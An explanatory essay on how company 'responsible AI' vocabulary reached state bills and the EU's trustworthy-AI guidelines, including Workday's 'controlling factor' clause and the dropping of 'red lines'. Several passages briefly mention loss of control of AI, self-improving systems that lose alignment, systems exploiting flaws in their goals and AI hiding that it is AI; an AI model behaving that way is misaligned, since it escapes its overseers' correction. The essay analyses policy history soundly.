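# How company vocabulary for responsible AI entered regulation, and whether it narrowed what regulators looked at

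## What is responsible AI vocabulary, and how can borrowing be shown?

"Responsible AI" is a label for principles and practices meant to make AI systems socially acceptable. Technology companies and consulting firms took it up around 2017, when they began to publish short lists of values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments and standards bodies now use much of the same wording in guidelines, technical standards and laws. Some critics argue that the vocabulary also drew regulators' attention toward some risks and away from others.

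The wording of a single clause can determine which software a law covers. In January and February 2024, legislators in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington introduced bills on software that helps to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The bills applied to a tool only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" or modified it to make such a decision, or to be a "controlling factor" in one. In The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Suzanne Smalley reported that the clause closely matched one in a confidential draft from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. The draft was a model bill, a template that an outside organisation offers to lawmakers. Workday defended the clause as a way to separate decisions that software controls from decisions that an informed person makes with its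 help. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because an employer could avoid every duty by claiming that a manager made the final decision.

### Labels, principles and procedures

Responsible AI vocabulary consists of umbrella labels, principle lists and names of procedures. The umbrella labels include "responsible AI" and a near-equivalent, "trustworthy AI", which the European Union's expert group and the US standards agency NIST prefer. A principle list is a short set of named values that an organisation promises its AI will respect. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, name Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture among the firms that have written such lists since 2017. Here, "vendor" means any company of this kind, whether it sells AI systems or advice about them.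 Staff use the procedures to put the values into practice. One example is the impact assessment, a written review of a system's purpose, likely effects and safeguards. Another is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm.

Three values appear on almost every list of responsible AI principles. Fairness means that a system does not unjustifiably treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Transparency means that people know when a system is in use and can learn how it contributed to a result. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what the system does.

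Companies and legislators can both use the word "accountability" while disagreeing about what it requires. Under the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), a bill known as AB 331, accountability would have included fines of up to $10,000 and, from 2026, lawsuits by members of the public. A Workday slide presentation also uses accountability as a heading, under which it divides tasks between the firms that develop AI tools and the firms that use them. Yet according to lawyers interviewed by The Record, the company's model bill gave workers no right to sue. It relied on impact assessments, which a company can carry out on its own product, whereas critics wanted audits by an outsider. Tollon and Vallor warn in general terms that a firm may adopt an artificially narrow definition of responsible AI that suits its interests, while keeping the reassuring label. They connect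 this with ethics washing, which means using ethical talk to look responsible while leaving practice unchanged or avoiding binding rules.

### Two meanings of control

"Control" needs more care than any other word in the subject, because people use it for two problems that have little in common.

One is human oversight, a person's ability to review, override or stop a particular AI system or decision. Workday's spokesperson meant this when describing a human "in the loop" who remains in control of a hiring decision. California's privacy agency turned the idea into a test in rules it finalised in September 2025. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Rashida Richardson explains the test in *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions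 of AI (Winters, Cavello and Richardson).

The other problem is loss of control, a situation in which no one, including the developer, could switch off or retrain a highly capable AI system if it pursued something its makers did not want. A recruiter could pass every part of California's test without anyone having checked for this risk.

The words do not always show which problem a speaker means. California senator Jerry McNerney promoted a 2025 bill on human oversight of employment decisions by saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported. The bill dealt with employers and their staff, although the quotation sounds like a warning about loss of control. Counting the word "control" would therefore greatly overstate regulators' interest in loss of control. The claim that company vocabulary narrowed regulation is mainly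 about loss of control, dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk (the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths).

### From company document to law

A phrase that originates in a company's publication can enter several kinds of official text, which differ in what they can require of anyone.

| Step | Usual author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Company document | A vendor | Binds nobody else, though a firm that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceiving its customers |
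| Guideline | An agency, an expert group or an intergovernmental body | Not binding, but often influential in practice |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Voluntary until a contract or a law requires it or rewards compliance |
| Law | A legislature, or an agency with power to make rules | Binding, with regulators and courts to enforce it |

"Regulatory text" covers every type of document listed below the company document in the table. The types in the middle of the table bind people more than their formal status suggests. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, point out that organisations often follow guidance because they expect enforcement later. Sometimes they are right, as when the US Department of Justice made existing web accessibility guidelines a requirement under disability law. Technical standards can gain legal weight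 in a similar way in the EU. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if it follows an official standard that covers them, so whoever words the standard has a large say in what the law requires.

A phrase can skip stages on its way into law. A model bill, for example, goes straight from its author to a legislature. But most bills fail. AB 331, which contained the "controlling factor" clause, died in committee on 1 February 2024. A phrase copied into a bill is therefore evidence of influence on the bill's drafters, but showing that the phrase reached a binding text requires a separate check.

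### Four grades of evidence

Borrowing here means that a regulatory text uses wording or structure from an earlier document. Four kinds of evidence can support a claim of borrowing, from strongest to weakest: matching text, acknowledged authorship or citation, shared personnel, and resemblance alone.

The first evidence of borrowing to look for is matching text, because long runs of identical words seldom arise by chance. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, sentence by sentence, with three model bills: Workday's, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Software scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar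 if at least ten of the model's sentences, each at least ten words long, scored 80% or higher. The results largely confirmed The Record's list of bills that resembled Workday's draft, but Connecticut's bill fell short of the threshold and one from Oklahoma met it.

Establishing who copied whom requires dates as well as matching text, and in the Workday case the dates do not settle the question. The "controlling factor" clause was already in the 16 March 2023 version of AB 331, almost a year before the six bills that The Record examined. CNTR (2025), a research centre at Brown University, lists a version of the Workday draft dated 7 March 2024, but the company may have written the clause earlier. Workday may have supplied the wording to California's drafters in 2023, taken it from them, or found it in a third document. The bills before the Illinois and Rhode Island General Assemblies use "a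 controlling factor", as AB 331 does, while The Record's quotation has "the controlling factor". This small difference is consistent with some states having copied from California, whatever California's own source was.

Acknowledgement can show who borrowed from whom. *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traced the bill's provisions to the White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and explained how the bill would carry out four of the Blueprint's five principles. Acknowledgement is weaker evidence than matching text because people cite for many reasons. Memon and colleagues studied AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico and found 61 citations from one state's document to another state's work. Only 8 marked an explicit adoption, in which the drafters took something specific and credited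 it. The other 53 pointed readers to the other state's material.

Acknowledgement can also reveal borrowing that text comparison misses. The sponsor of the Connecticut bill told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. His bill is the one that Pham and colleagues' threshold excluded. They analysed only the latest version of each bill, and his was still changing when The Record's article appeared, so later edits may have removed sentences that matched the draft.

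Shared personnel, where someone who worked for a vendor also worked on the regulatory text, is weaker evidence still. For example, B Cavello had jobs at IBM Watson and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with technology companies among its members, before advising Senator Ron Wyden, the sponsor of the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act. That career shows that ideas could have reached the bill, but not that any did. The 2022 version of the bill also widened the definition of an automated decision system, a change that a business lobby is unlikely to have asked for. A lack of shared personnel proves little too, because a document can draw on an organisation's work without naming it as a contributor. Among the 22 school guidance documents that credit contributors, Memon and colleagues found that 21 cite a nonprofit organisation and only 7 name one as a contributor.

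The remaining kind of evidence, resemblance, is the most common and the easiest to overrate. Suppose a university publishes a charter in 2018 that calls for AI to be fair, explainable and open to appeal. A payroll company puts the same three principles on its website in 2020, and a labour ministry issues guidance in 2022 that lists them in the same order. The ministry's staff could have worked from the charter, in which case the guidance would read the same if the company had never existed. Someone who knows only the website and the guidance will conclude that the ministry copied the company. Now suppose the company had added that explanations should be "proportionate to business need", and the ministry's text includes that qualification too. The charter cannot account for the phrase, so the company becomes a more plausible source.

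State AI bills contain wording from common ancestors of this sort. AB 331 defines a consequential decision as one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life. Wyden's federal bill had almost the same phrase in 2022, so finding it in a company's draft would not show that the company originated it. AB 331 also shares the odd expression "workers management" with the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, but the European Commission had already used it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. "Controlling factor" is a better clue to borrowing because it does not appear in the federal bill's definitions.

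### A claim that could be false

Narrowing means that regulators paid less attention to some risks because of how the subject was worded. The testable claim is that drafters who took more of their wording from vendors paid less attention to loss of control, dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk than they would have without that wording. The claim fails if the drafters did not borrow, if their texts are no narrower than comparable ones, or if something other than the borrowing made them narrow.

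The best evidence that company vocabulary narrowed what regulators looked at would be successive drafts of a single text in which a passage on loss of control disappeared after vendors proposed other language. Testimony from drafters would also help, as would pairs of texts from the same year and with the same legal remit, one full of vendor wording and the other not. Evidence against the claim would include narrow texts that borrow nothing from vendors, texts full of vendor wording that still address catastrophic risk, and signs that regulators had chosen to focus on discrimination before any borrowing took place.

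Any such comparison needs a measure of attention that is separate from the measure of borrowing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a possible measure, a tool that scores how relevant a policy text is to each of a range of policy areas, regardless of the words it shares with other texts. Pham and colleagues offer a rougher measure. They sorted their bills by topic into seven clusters, the largest being synthetic content and generative AI (542 bills) and AI task forces (531). No cluster is about loss of control or catastrophic risk, but seven broad clusters can easily hide a small subject. For example, a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems is in the consumer protection cluster. Only a few of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any of the three model bills, so Workday's template cannot explain what the whole collection leaves out.

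AB 331 shows how hard it will be to prove that company vocabulary narrowed regulation. The bill was narrow in the relevant sense, since its one firm prohibition concerned discrimination. But its acknowledged source was the White House Blueprint, and nineteen business associations opposed the bill. Attributing its narrowness to company vocabulary would require showing that the Blueprint itself had drawn on vendors' language.

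The focus on fairness may also have a simpler explanation, which is that drafters wrote about discrimination because it had already happened. In *Lineage Entries*, Ben Winters recalls that those who drafted the 2019 version of the federal bill knew of a discriminatory algorithm at Amazon, facial recognition that failed on Black faces, and a federal case over housing advertisements on Meta's platforms. Winters also believes that attention has since shifted from current harms toward speculative ones. By 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, state legislators were examining frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Any narrowing of state legislators' attention may therefore have been short-lived.

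## Which terms did companies and consultancies coin?

Tollon and Vallor give the most definite account of where the term "responsible AI" came from. Their history, published in June 2025, is the first half of a study for BRAID, a publicly funded British programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on AI. They date the term to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms used it as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for their research programmes. But the first "Responsible AI guidelines" in their timeline, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, date from 2018, so the 2017 date needs support from the companies' own papers.

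### The first dated uses of the label

Of the large firms, PwC, which audits and advises other companies, has the earliest use of "responsible AI" with a fairly firm date. The cover of its *Accelerating innovation* (2017) reads "Responsible artificial intelligence study 2017", and a production code on the last page begins with 170503, which suggests a date of about 3 May. PwC was writing for company boards that hesitated to approve AI projects. In its survey of chief executives, 67% expected AI and automation to damage stakeholders' trust in their industry within five years. PwC recommended that companies be open about how they use AI, which jobs it performs and which decisions it makes, and called this openness the essence of "responsible AI". The stated aim was to speed up innovation by giving boards assurance, so the framework covers the business case and the choice of suppliers as well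 as data quality and compliance.

Accenture, another consultancy, treated "responsible AI" as its own term. Accenture (2017) announced on 19 October that it had joined the Partnership on AI. Paul Daugherty, its chief technology and innovation officer, spoke of "what we call Responsible AI", which meant being "fair, accountable, honest, transparent and human-centric".

The firm also used the label in Washington that year. *Artificial Intelligence Opportunity and Challenges* (Sachdev and Bramblet, 2017), a set of Accenture slides on the US Treasury's website, has a heading that reads "Responsible AI will enable AI to flourish". The audience voted on questions by texting the code FACI, the initials of the Federal Advisory Committee on Insurance, which advises the Treasury, so the committee was probably the audience. The last question was who should deal with AI's "black box" problem, and one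 option was regulators "with inputs from insurance companies". A US advisory body therefore probably saw the label in the year it appeared, but the slides don't show that anyone there adopted it.

Accenture soon had a senior post for responsible AI. MIT Technology Review described Rumman Chowdhury as the leader of the firm's global initiative on the subject. She also worked with the World Economic Forum and with IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. A rival Accenture label, "Citizen AI", did less well. Fuller promoted it in *Accenture's Tech Vision 2018 Trend* as the idea that businesses must "raise" their AI systems to act as responsible members of society. When the US standards agency NIST later asked for advice on its AI risk framework, Accenture described its own "Responsible AI practice".

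Microsoft and Google had set out their values before they labelled them "responsible AI". Smith and Shum's January 2018 post *The Future Computed*, which announced a Microsoft book of the same name, called the company's six values "ethical principles", although the book has a chapter on principles, policies and laws "for the Responsible Use of AI". By 2020, Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* presented the six values under a new heading, and the company had an Office of Responsible AI to apply them. The office worked alongside an older committee called Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research).

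Microsoft dates its Aether committee to 2016 in the 2020 document but to 2017 in a later account, where it adds that the committee's purpose was to focus on "responsible AI issues". Company histories like these are weak evidence of who used a word first. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Positions ‘Responsible’ AI At Centre Of Digital Transformation Vision* covers an event that may have taken place in 2016. That date would make Microsoft's use of "responsible" older than PwC's, though the word may have been the headline writer's.

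When Google announced its AI principles in June 2018, it wrote of a "deep responsibility" and of sharing knowledge "responsibly", but did not use the phrase "responsible AI".

### Why firms preferred "responsible" to "ethical"

Academics had already written a good deal about "AI ethics" by this time, so Tollon and Vallor treat the preference for "responsible" as a choice and offer one possible reason for it. "Responsible" is a compliment, and a company can apply it to its AI work without defining what is good about that work. "Ethics" suggests open questions, such as what justice requires, that a company may have no interest in asking. It also seems to require people trained in moral and political theory, whereas responsibility can look like a matter of following the right process, with checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks, which engineers can handle themselves.

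This is plausible, but it rests on what the words connote, and no record has surfaced of a company comparing the two terms. Microsoft fits the explanation only in part. It used "ethical principles" in January 2018 and changed its heading as it moved from writing principles to running an office that reviewed products. PwC's study suggests a simpler motive, which is that PwC's customers were afraid of losing trust and PwC had assurance to sell. Accenture's later definition of responsible AI, which Tollon and Vallor quote, is consistent with both explanations. It describes AI developed "with good intention" so that companies can "engender trust and scale AI with confidence". It no longer mentions honesty, which was one of the five qualities in 2017.

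Smith and Shum called for "shared responsibility", arguing that the technology sector would not create AI alone. Microsoft's *Our shared responsibility for AI* gave the same message to the company's business partners.

Companies struggled to meet even the less demanding standard of following a process. Tollon and Vallor cite a 2021 count by De Laat, who found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete step to put them into practice.

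### The lists of 2016 to 2019

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, began the series with an essay in Slate, which ASU News' *In the news* (2016) reported that June. In September, Quartz asked him what had come of his call for transparent and accountable machines, and he said his first task was to lay out principles inside Microsoft.

In the same week, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI with eight "tenets". Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) traced some of them to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the Hippocratic Oath. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft told Xconomy that the Partnership's research might help guide regulators toward the contexts where regulation was appropriate, although the founders did not set it up to lobby.

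IBM followed in January 2017 with three principles, which its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) tied Google's list of principles to a revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees petitioned against the contract in April 2018, and dozens resigned in May.

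| List | Items |
|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, September 2016 | Benefit as many people as possible; inform and listen to the public; research AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects openly; be accountable to stakeholders; involve business; protect privacy, security and human rights and make AI robust and trustworthy; make AI understandable; cooperate |
| IBM, January 2017 | Purpose (to augment human intelligence); transparency; skills |
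| Microsoft, January 2018 | Fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Broadly distributed benefits; long-term safety; technical leadership; cooperative orientation |
| Google, June 2018 | Social benefit; avoiding unfair bias; safety; accountability to people; privacy; scientific excellence; availability for uses that accord with the principles. Excluded: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and uses contrary to international law and human rights |

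All the companies on this list made some promise about safety or human control, but they mostly meant the safety of ordinary products. The Partnership on AI sought technology that "operates within secure constraints", wording already in the launch text reproduced in BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*. Microsoft explains "reliability and safety" by asking how a system might function well in different conditions, including ones its designers did not intend it for.

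Google promised more, including cautious design, tests in constrained environments, monitoring after release and adherence to "best practices in AI safety research". By 2018 that field already covered systems that exploit flaws in the goals people set for them. A reader who knew this could interpret the promise as covering such systems, but Google did not say so explicitly.

The promises about control vary more. IBM stated that AI systems should remain within human control, but it assumed they would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. Google listed "appropriate human direction and control" under accountability, next to feedback, explanations and appeals, so the phrase referred to human oversight. Google also promised people "control over the use of data" under privacy, a third meaning that has nothing to do with stopping a system.

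Microsoft used the term "accountability" for quite different aims within seven years. In 2016, Digital Trends reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted accountability "so that humans can undo unintended harm". That came closer to the problem of correcting a system that goes wrong than Microsoft's 2018 list, which has only the word "accountability". In 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI* expanded the idea again and called for AI that "remains under human control".

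PwC wrote about control in more technical detail than any of these lists. In a 2017 study, it warned that no one can guarantee good behaviour from complex autonomous agents, and that AI might operate "beyond the boundaries of reasonable control". It recommended "red lines", a "behaviour inhibitor" that overrides the main algorithm, and the ability to shut down "rogue" components without stopping a whole platform. PwC gave a cap on the value of an algorithm's trades as an example of a red line, and the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets as an example of a systemic risk, though out of context its recommendations could be read as a plan to contain a superintelligence. Its 2019 guide did mention harms as severe as "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons", alongside a framework of five dimensions for companies designing AI applications.

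Google's exclusions dealt with grave harm more directly, but Google qualified them. It would still proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it judged the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons clause applied only where injuring people was the technology's principal purpose, and Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google's *AI Principles*, an undated version of the list, adds a warning that the exclusions "may evolve". Tollon and Vallor report that Google abandoned its promises on weapons and harmful applications on 5 February 2025.

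The OpenAI Charter has little in common with the other lists, and has no principle on bias, privacy or explanation. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that a race to build AGI would leave too little time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It also promised to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

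OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory without commercial products, which may explain some of the difference from Microsoft and Google. Tollon and Vallor nevertheless place its 2018 guidelines under the "Responsible AI" heading. Whether company vocabulary included catastrophic risk from early on depends on whether that label covers the Charter, because the lists from firms that sold AI contained very little about it.

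### What the firms took from others

Academics were using most of the individual values before any company listed them. Computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, eighteen months before Nadella's essay. A conference with the same three words in its name began in 2018. Tollon and Vallor recount that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented their finding there that facial recognition performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so academic and company sources overlapped. Terah Lyons, executive director of the companies' own non-profit, later told Congress that the organization's subjects included "fairness, accountability, and transparency of AI systems".

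Matching text shows that the demand for explainable AI passed in the opposite direction, from government to a consultancy. One of Accenture's Treasury slides plots types of machine learning by accuracy and explainability, and lists the questions "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?". The chart and questions come from the Explainable AI programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2016. A Treasury official who picked up the idea from Accenture would therefore have been adopting one that came from another part of the same government. "Human-centric" was also borrowed, since human-centred design had an international standard by 1999.

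Academic attention also moved in the direction that critics attribute to vendors. Tollon and Vallor say the first conference on the ethics of AI, in 2012, was mainly about artificial general intelligence and whether such systems would stay predictable. After 2016, they write, scholars turned to harms from products already on sale, following scandals over AI in recruitment, facial recognition, criminal sentencing and voter profiling. Borenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, counted 10 articles with both AI and ethics in the title in 2015 and 342 in 2020. Someone drafting rules in 2019 who read only academic work would have found plenty about bias. Tollon and Vallor consider the change an improvement because they think the earlier concerns were speculative.

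Wording on loss of control was also available. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the 23 Asilomar principles in January 2017 after a conference of AI researchers. They include human control over which decisions to delegate, planning for catastrophic or existential risks, and strict safety measures for systems that can improve themselves. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI signed them. Microsoft and Google wrote their lists a year or more later and included nothing comparable. This is evidence that the companies were selective, but it doesn't show why. They may have wanted to avoid an alarming subject or thought it irrelevant to the products they were selling in 2018.

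The word "responsible" has a European precursor in responsible research and innovation, an approach that spread through EU research policy in the early 2010s. It calls for scientists and the public to consider a technology's effects while it is still in development. Tollon and Vallor quote a 2013 definition, "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation". They see responsible AI as similar, because both attach responsibility to the technology more than to its owners. Accenture's slides list "stewardship" among the drivers of responsible AI, but the word is too common in business to prove that it came from the European approach.

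Two uses from outside industry in 2017 make it harder to credit the firms with coining the whole phrase. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology, published an article called "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" in September, a month before Accenture's announcement. In November the University of Montreal launched a draft declaration on the responsible development of AI. PwC's study is older than both, but nothing suggests that either drew on it, and all of them could have taken the adjective from responsible research and innovation. Dignum later sat on the EU's expert group on AI, so the word could have reached official texts without going through a vendor. Tollon and Vallor are right about the date and about who spread the label most visibly, but the evidence does not show that a firm coined it.

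The term "trustworthy AI" owes its standing to a public body, although industry had used the adjective earlier. Bill Gates made "Trustworthy Computing" a Microsoft slogan in January 2002, in a memo about the security, privacy and availability of ordinary software. The Partnership's tenets applied the adjective to AI in 2016, in the phrase "robust, reliable, trustworthy". The EU's expert group then made "trustworthy AI" the name of a policy, with a draft in December 2018 and final guidelines in April 2019. Tollon and Vallor credit the group with popularizing the term among policymakers and academics.

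If a regulatory text groups these common words the way a particular firm does, the wording may have come from that firm. Microsoft, for example, uses six headings that pair safety with reliability and privacy with security. The table sorts the main labels and values. It omits names of procedures, such as red teaming and model cards, which have separate histories.

| Term | Origin | Main evidence |
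|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Popularised by firms; coinage unproven | PwC in about May 2017 and Accenture in October, but also Dignum in September and an older European research policy |
| Trustworthy AI | Popularised by the EU's expert group, with an adjective from industry | Microsoft's software slogan of 2002 and the Partnership's tenets of 2016 came before the EU guidelines |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Taken by firms from academics | Workshops under that name from 2014 |
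| Explainable AI | Taken by firms from publicly funded research | Accenture's slide repeats DARPA's questions |
| Human-centric AI | Adapted by firms from design research | International standard on human-centred design in 1999 |
| Catastrophic risk and AGI safety | Taken up by OpenAI from academics and non-profits | 2012 conference and Asilomar principles came before the OpenAI Charter |
| Citizen AI | Apparently coined by a firm | Accenture in 2018; little later use |

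## What did industry change in the EU's ethics guidelines?

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which made "trustworthy AI" a policy term. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, but several of their headings have since become legal duties in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The drafting is unusually well documented because some members told journalists what their colleagues had taken out.

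### Who sat on the group

Companies held 23 of the 52 seats. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* names Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among them. It counts 26 industry members, half the total, when lobby associations are included, and only four ethics experts. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 business members, but out of 56, perhaps because some seats changed hands.

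The seat counts leave out some ties between companies and members. Klöver and Fanta counted three voices for the software company SAP: its own expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Microsoft, Facebook and Apple had no seats, but they belonged to DigitalEurope, whose director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was a member of the group.

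The Commission had first planned for more experts from civil society and fewer from companies, according to internal documents described by EUobserver. Thiébault Weber, who represented European trade unions, said members did not even know the selection criteria. A Commission spokesperson defended the group's range of expertise and its geographical and gender balance. The spokesperson said it had few ethicists because the work "didn't only focus on ethics". Bonefeld-Dahl called the group "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

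Smuha (2019), the official who coordinated the group, gave the fullest defence of companies' involvement in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that companies had to take part because they would apply the guidelines. She added that the members had to adopt the text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others.

That is a good reply to the charge that industry wrote the guidelines, but a weaker one to the charge that industry removed parts of them, because under a consensus rule, members who can't get their own wording accepted can still block other members' wording by refusing to sign. Accounts of both disputed deletions include a threat to leave.

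### What the group took from company lists

EUobserver reports that Google's representative proposed pasting part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the EU text, and that the group refused. Sabine Köszegi, a member of the group and a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, said there was nothing wrong with Google's guidelines as such, but that the company's conduct in practice angered people.

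Company principles did reach the group indirectly, as its members acknowledged. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) took its five principles from AI4People, a project whose paper on AI ethics lists the philosopher Luciano Floridi as first author. The project had surveyed six sets of principles and sorted them under four headings from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it. One of the six sets was the Partnership on AI's tenets. The others came from the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, a Commission ethics group, a House of Lords committee and the Asilomar conference.

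The draft's sources included the Asilomar principles, which warned about catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, as well as the companies' tenets. Little of those warnings appears in the draft's own principles. Under "do no harm", AI HLEG mentioned physical, psychological, financial and social harm, then wrote mostly about data, discrimination and vulnerable people. Under autonomy, it called for freedom from "subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", which sounds like a concern about loss of control, but it explained this through a consumer's right to opt out. Academics did this part of the condensing, using categories from medical ethics.

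The draft also had ten practical requirements: accountability, data governance, design for all, governance of AI autonomy, non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. By April the group had merged these into six and added a seventh, on society and the environment. Two of the new headings, "technical robustness and safety" and "privacy and data governance", look a little like Microsoft's "reliability and safety" and "privacy and security". But anyone shortening the December list might have made the same pairs, so the resemblance doesn't show that the group borrowed from Microsoft.

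The merger also changed how the group described control. In December it had a requirement called "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", under which developers should test a system more, and govern it more strictly, the more autonomy they gave it. They should also ensure that it kept behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This matters for controlling capable systems because people cannot check every action of a system that works mostly alone. In the final text the heading became "human agency and oversight", which puts the emphasis on the person using the system. The group kept a version of the rule, under which a system needed more testing the less oversight a person could exercise.

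### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Two members had the job of deciding what AI should never do in Europe: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held workshops and drew up a list that, according to Klöver and Fanta, included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

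A leaked early draft of the guidelines listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI". *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, quotes this draft. Freshfields is a law firm that had taken part in workshops held by the expert group that wrote the guidelines. In the draft that the group published in December, a similar list appeared under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a statement that the members "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns. The April text kept the phrase "critical concerns" and added a discussion of "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

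The most important change therefore came before December, so the public consultation cannot have caused it. Metzinger blames industry members for it. He told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed.

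Bonefeld-Dahl declined to answer Klöver and Fanta on this point. In a May 2019 article, reposted by the Dukakis Institute as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, she described the group's work as balanced and said, "We need to get it right, not to stop European innovation and welfare". She said the aim was also to avoid misuse of AI.

Metzinger and Pachl lost the argument, which is a reason for some caution about their accounts. But they worked for different organisations, their accounts agree, and the leaked draft confirms that a list of red lines existed. The change suited Microsoft. Its senior director for EU government affairs, Cornelia Kutterer, wrote in a comment on the December draft that the group had "taken the right approach" in choosing "concerns" over "red lines". Her comment came too late to have caused the change, however. Industry was also divided, since Bergmann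 of Zalando had helped to write the list of red lines.

The final document still contains some non-negotiable principles, so Metzinger overstates the loss when he says it has none. Smuha quotes a passage stating that certain rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". The document also says that if a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". But it no longer names any use as off limits. This matters to companies because a developer can usually argue that its own trade-off is acceptable, but would have much less to argue about under a flat ban on scoring citizens.

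PwC had already recommended "red lines" in its 2017 study, meaning limits that a firm would set for its own software. According to Metzinger, company members objected when a public body proposed to set them.

### The passage on long-term risks

The December draft ended its list of concerns with a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". AI HLEG conceded that these scenarios were speculative and perhaps very improbable, but argued that some could do very great harm, and proposed spending money to reduce the uncertainty. It gave three examples: AI that has conscious experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, it added that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them".

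This was a clear description, in an official 2018 EU working paper, of how people might lose control of AI. The other two examples were about different things. One was machine consciousness, where the worry was partly that conscious machines might suffer. A member could have objected to the subsection because of that idea and still taken loss of control seriously.

The group described the subsection as "highly controversial" and asked the public for views. It had received more than 500 comments on the draft by the time the consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha writes that the comments were split over artificial general intelligence in much the same way as the group's members. The members kept arguing about it "until the last hour of the last meeting". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician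 who writes about extreme risks from AI, helped Metzinger draft material towards the end, but none of it got into the final version.

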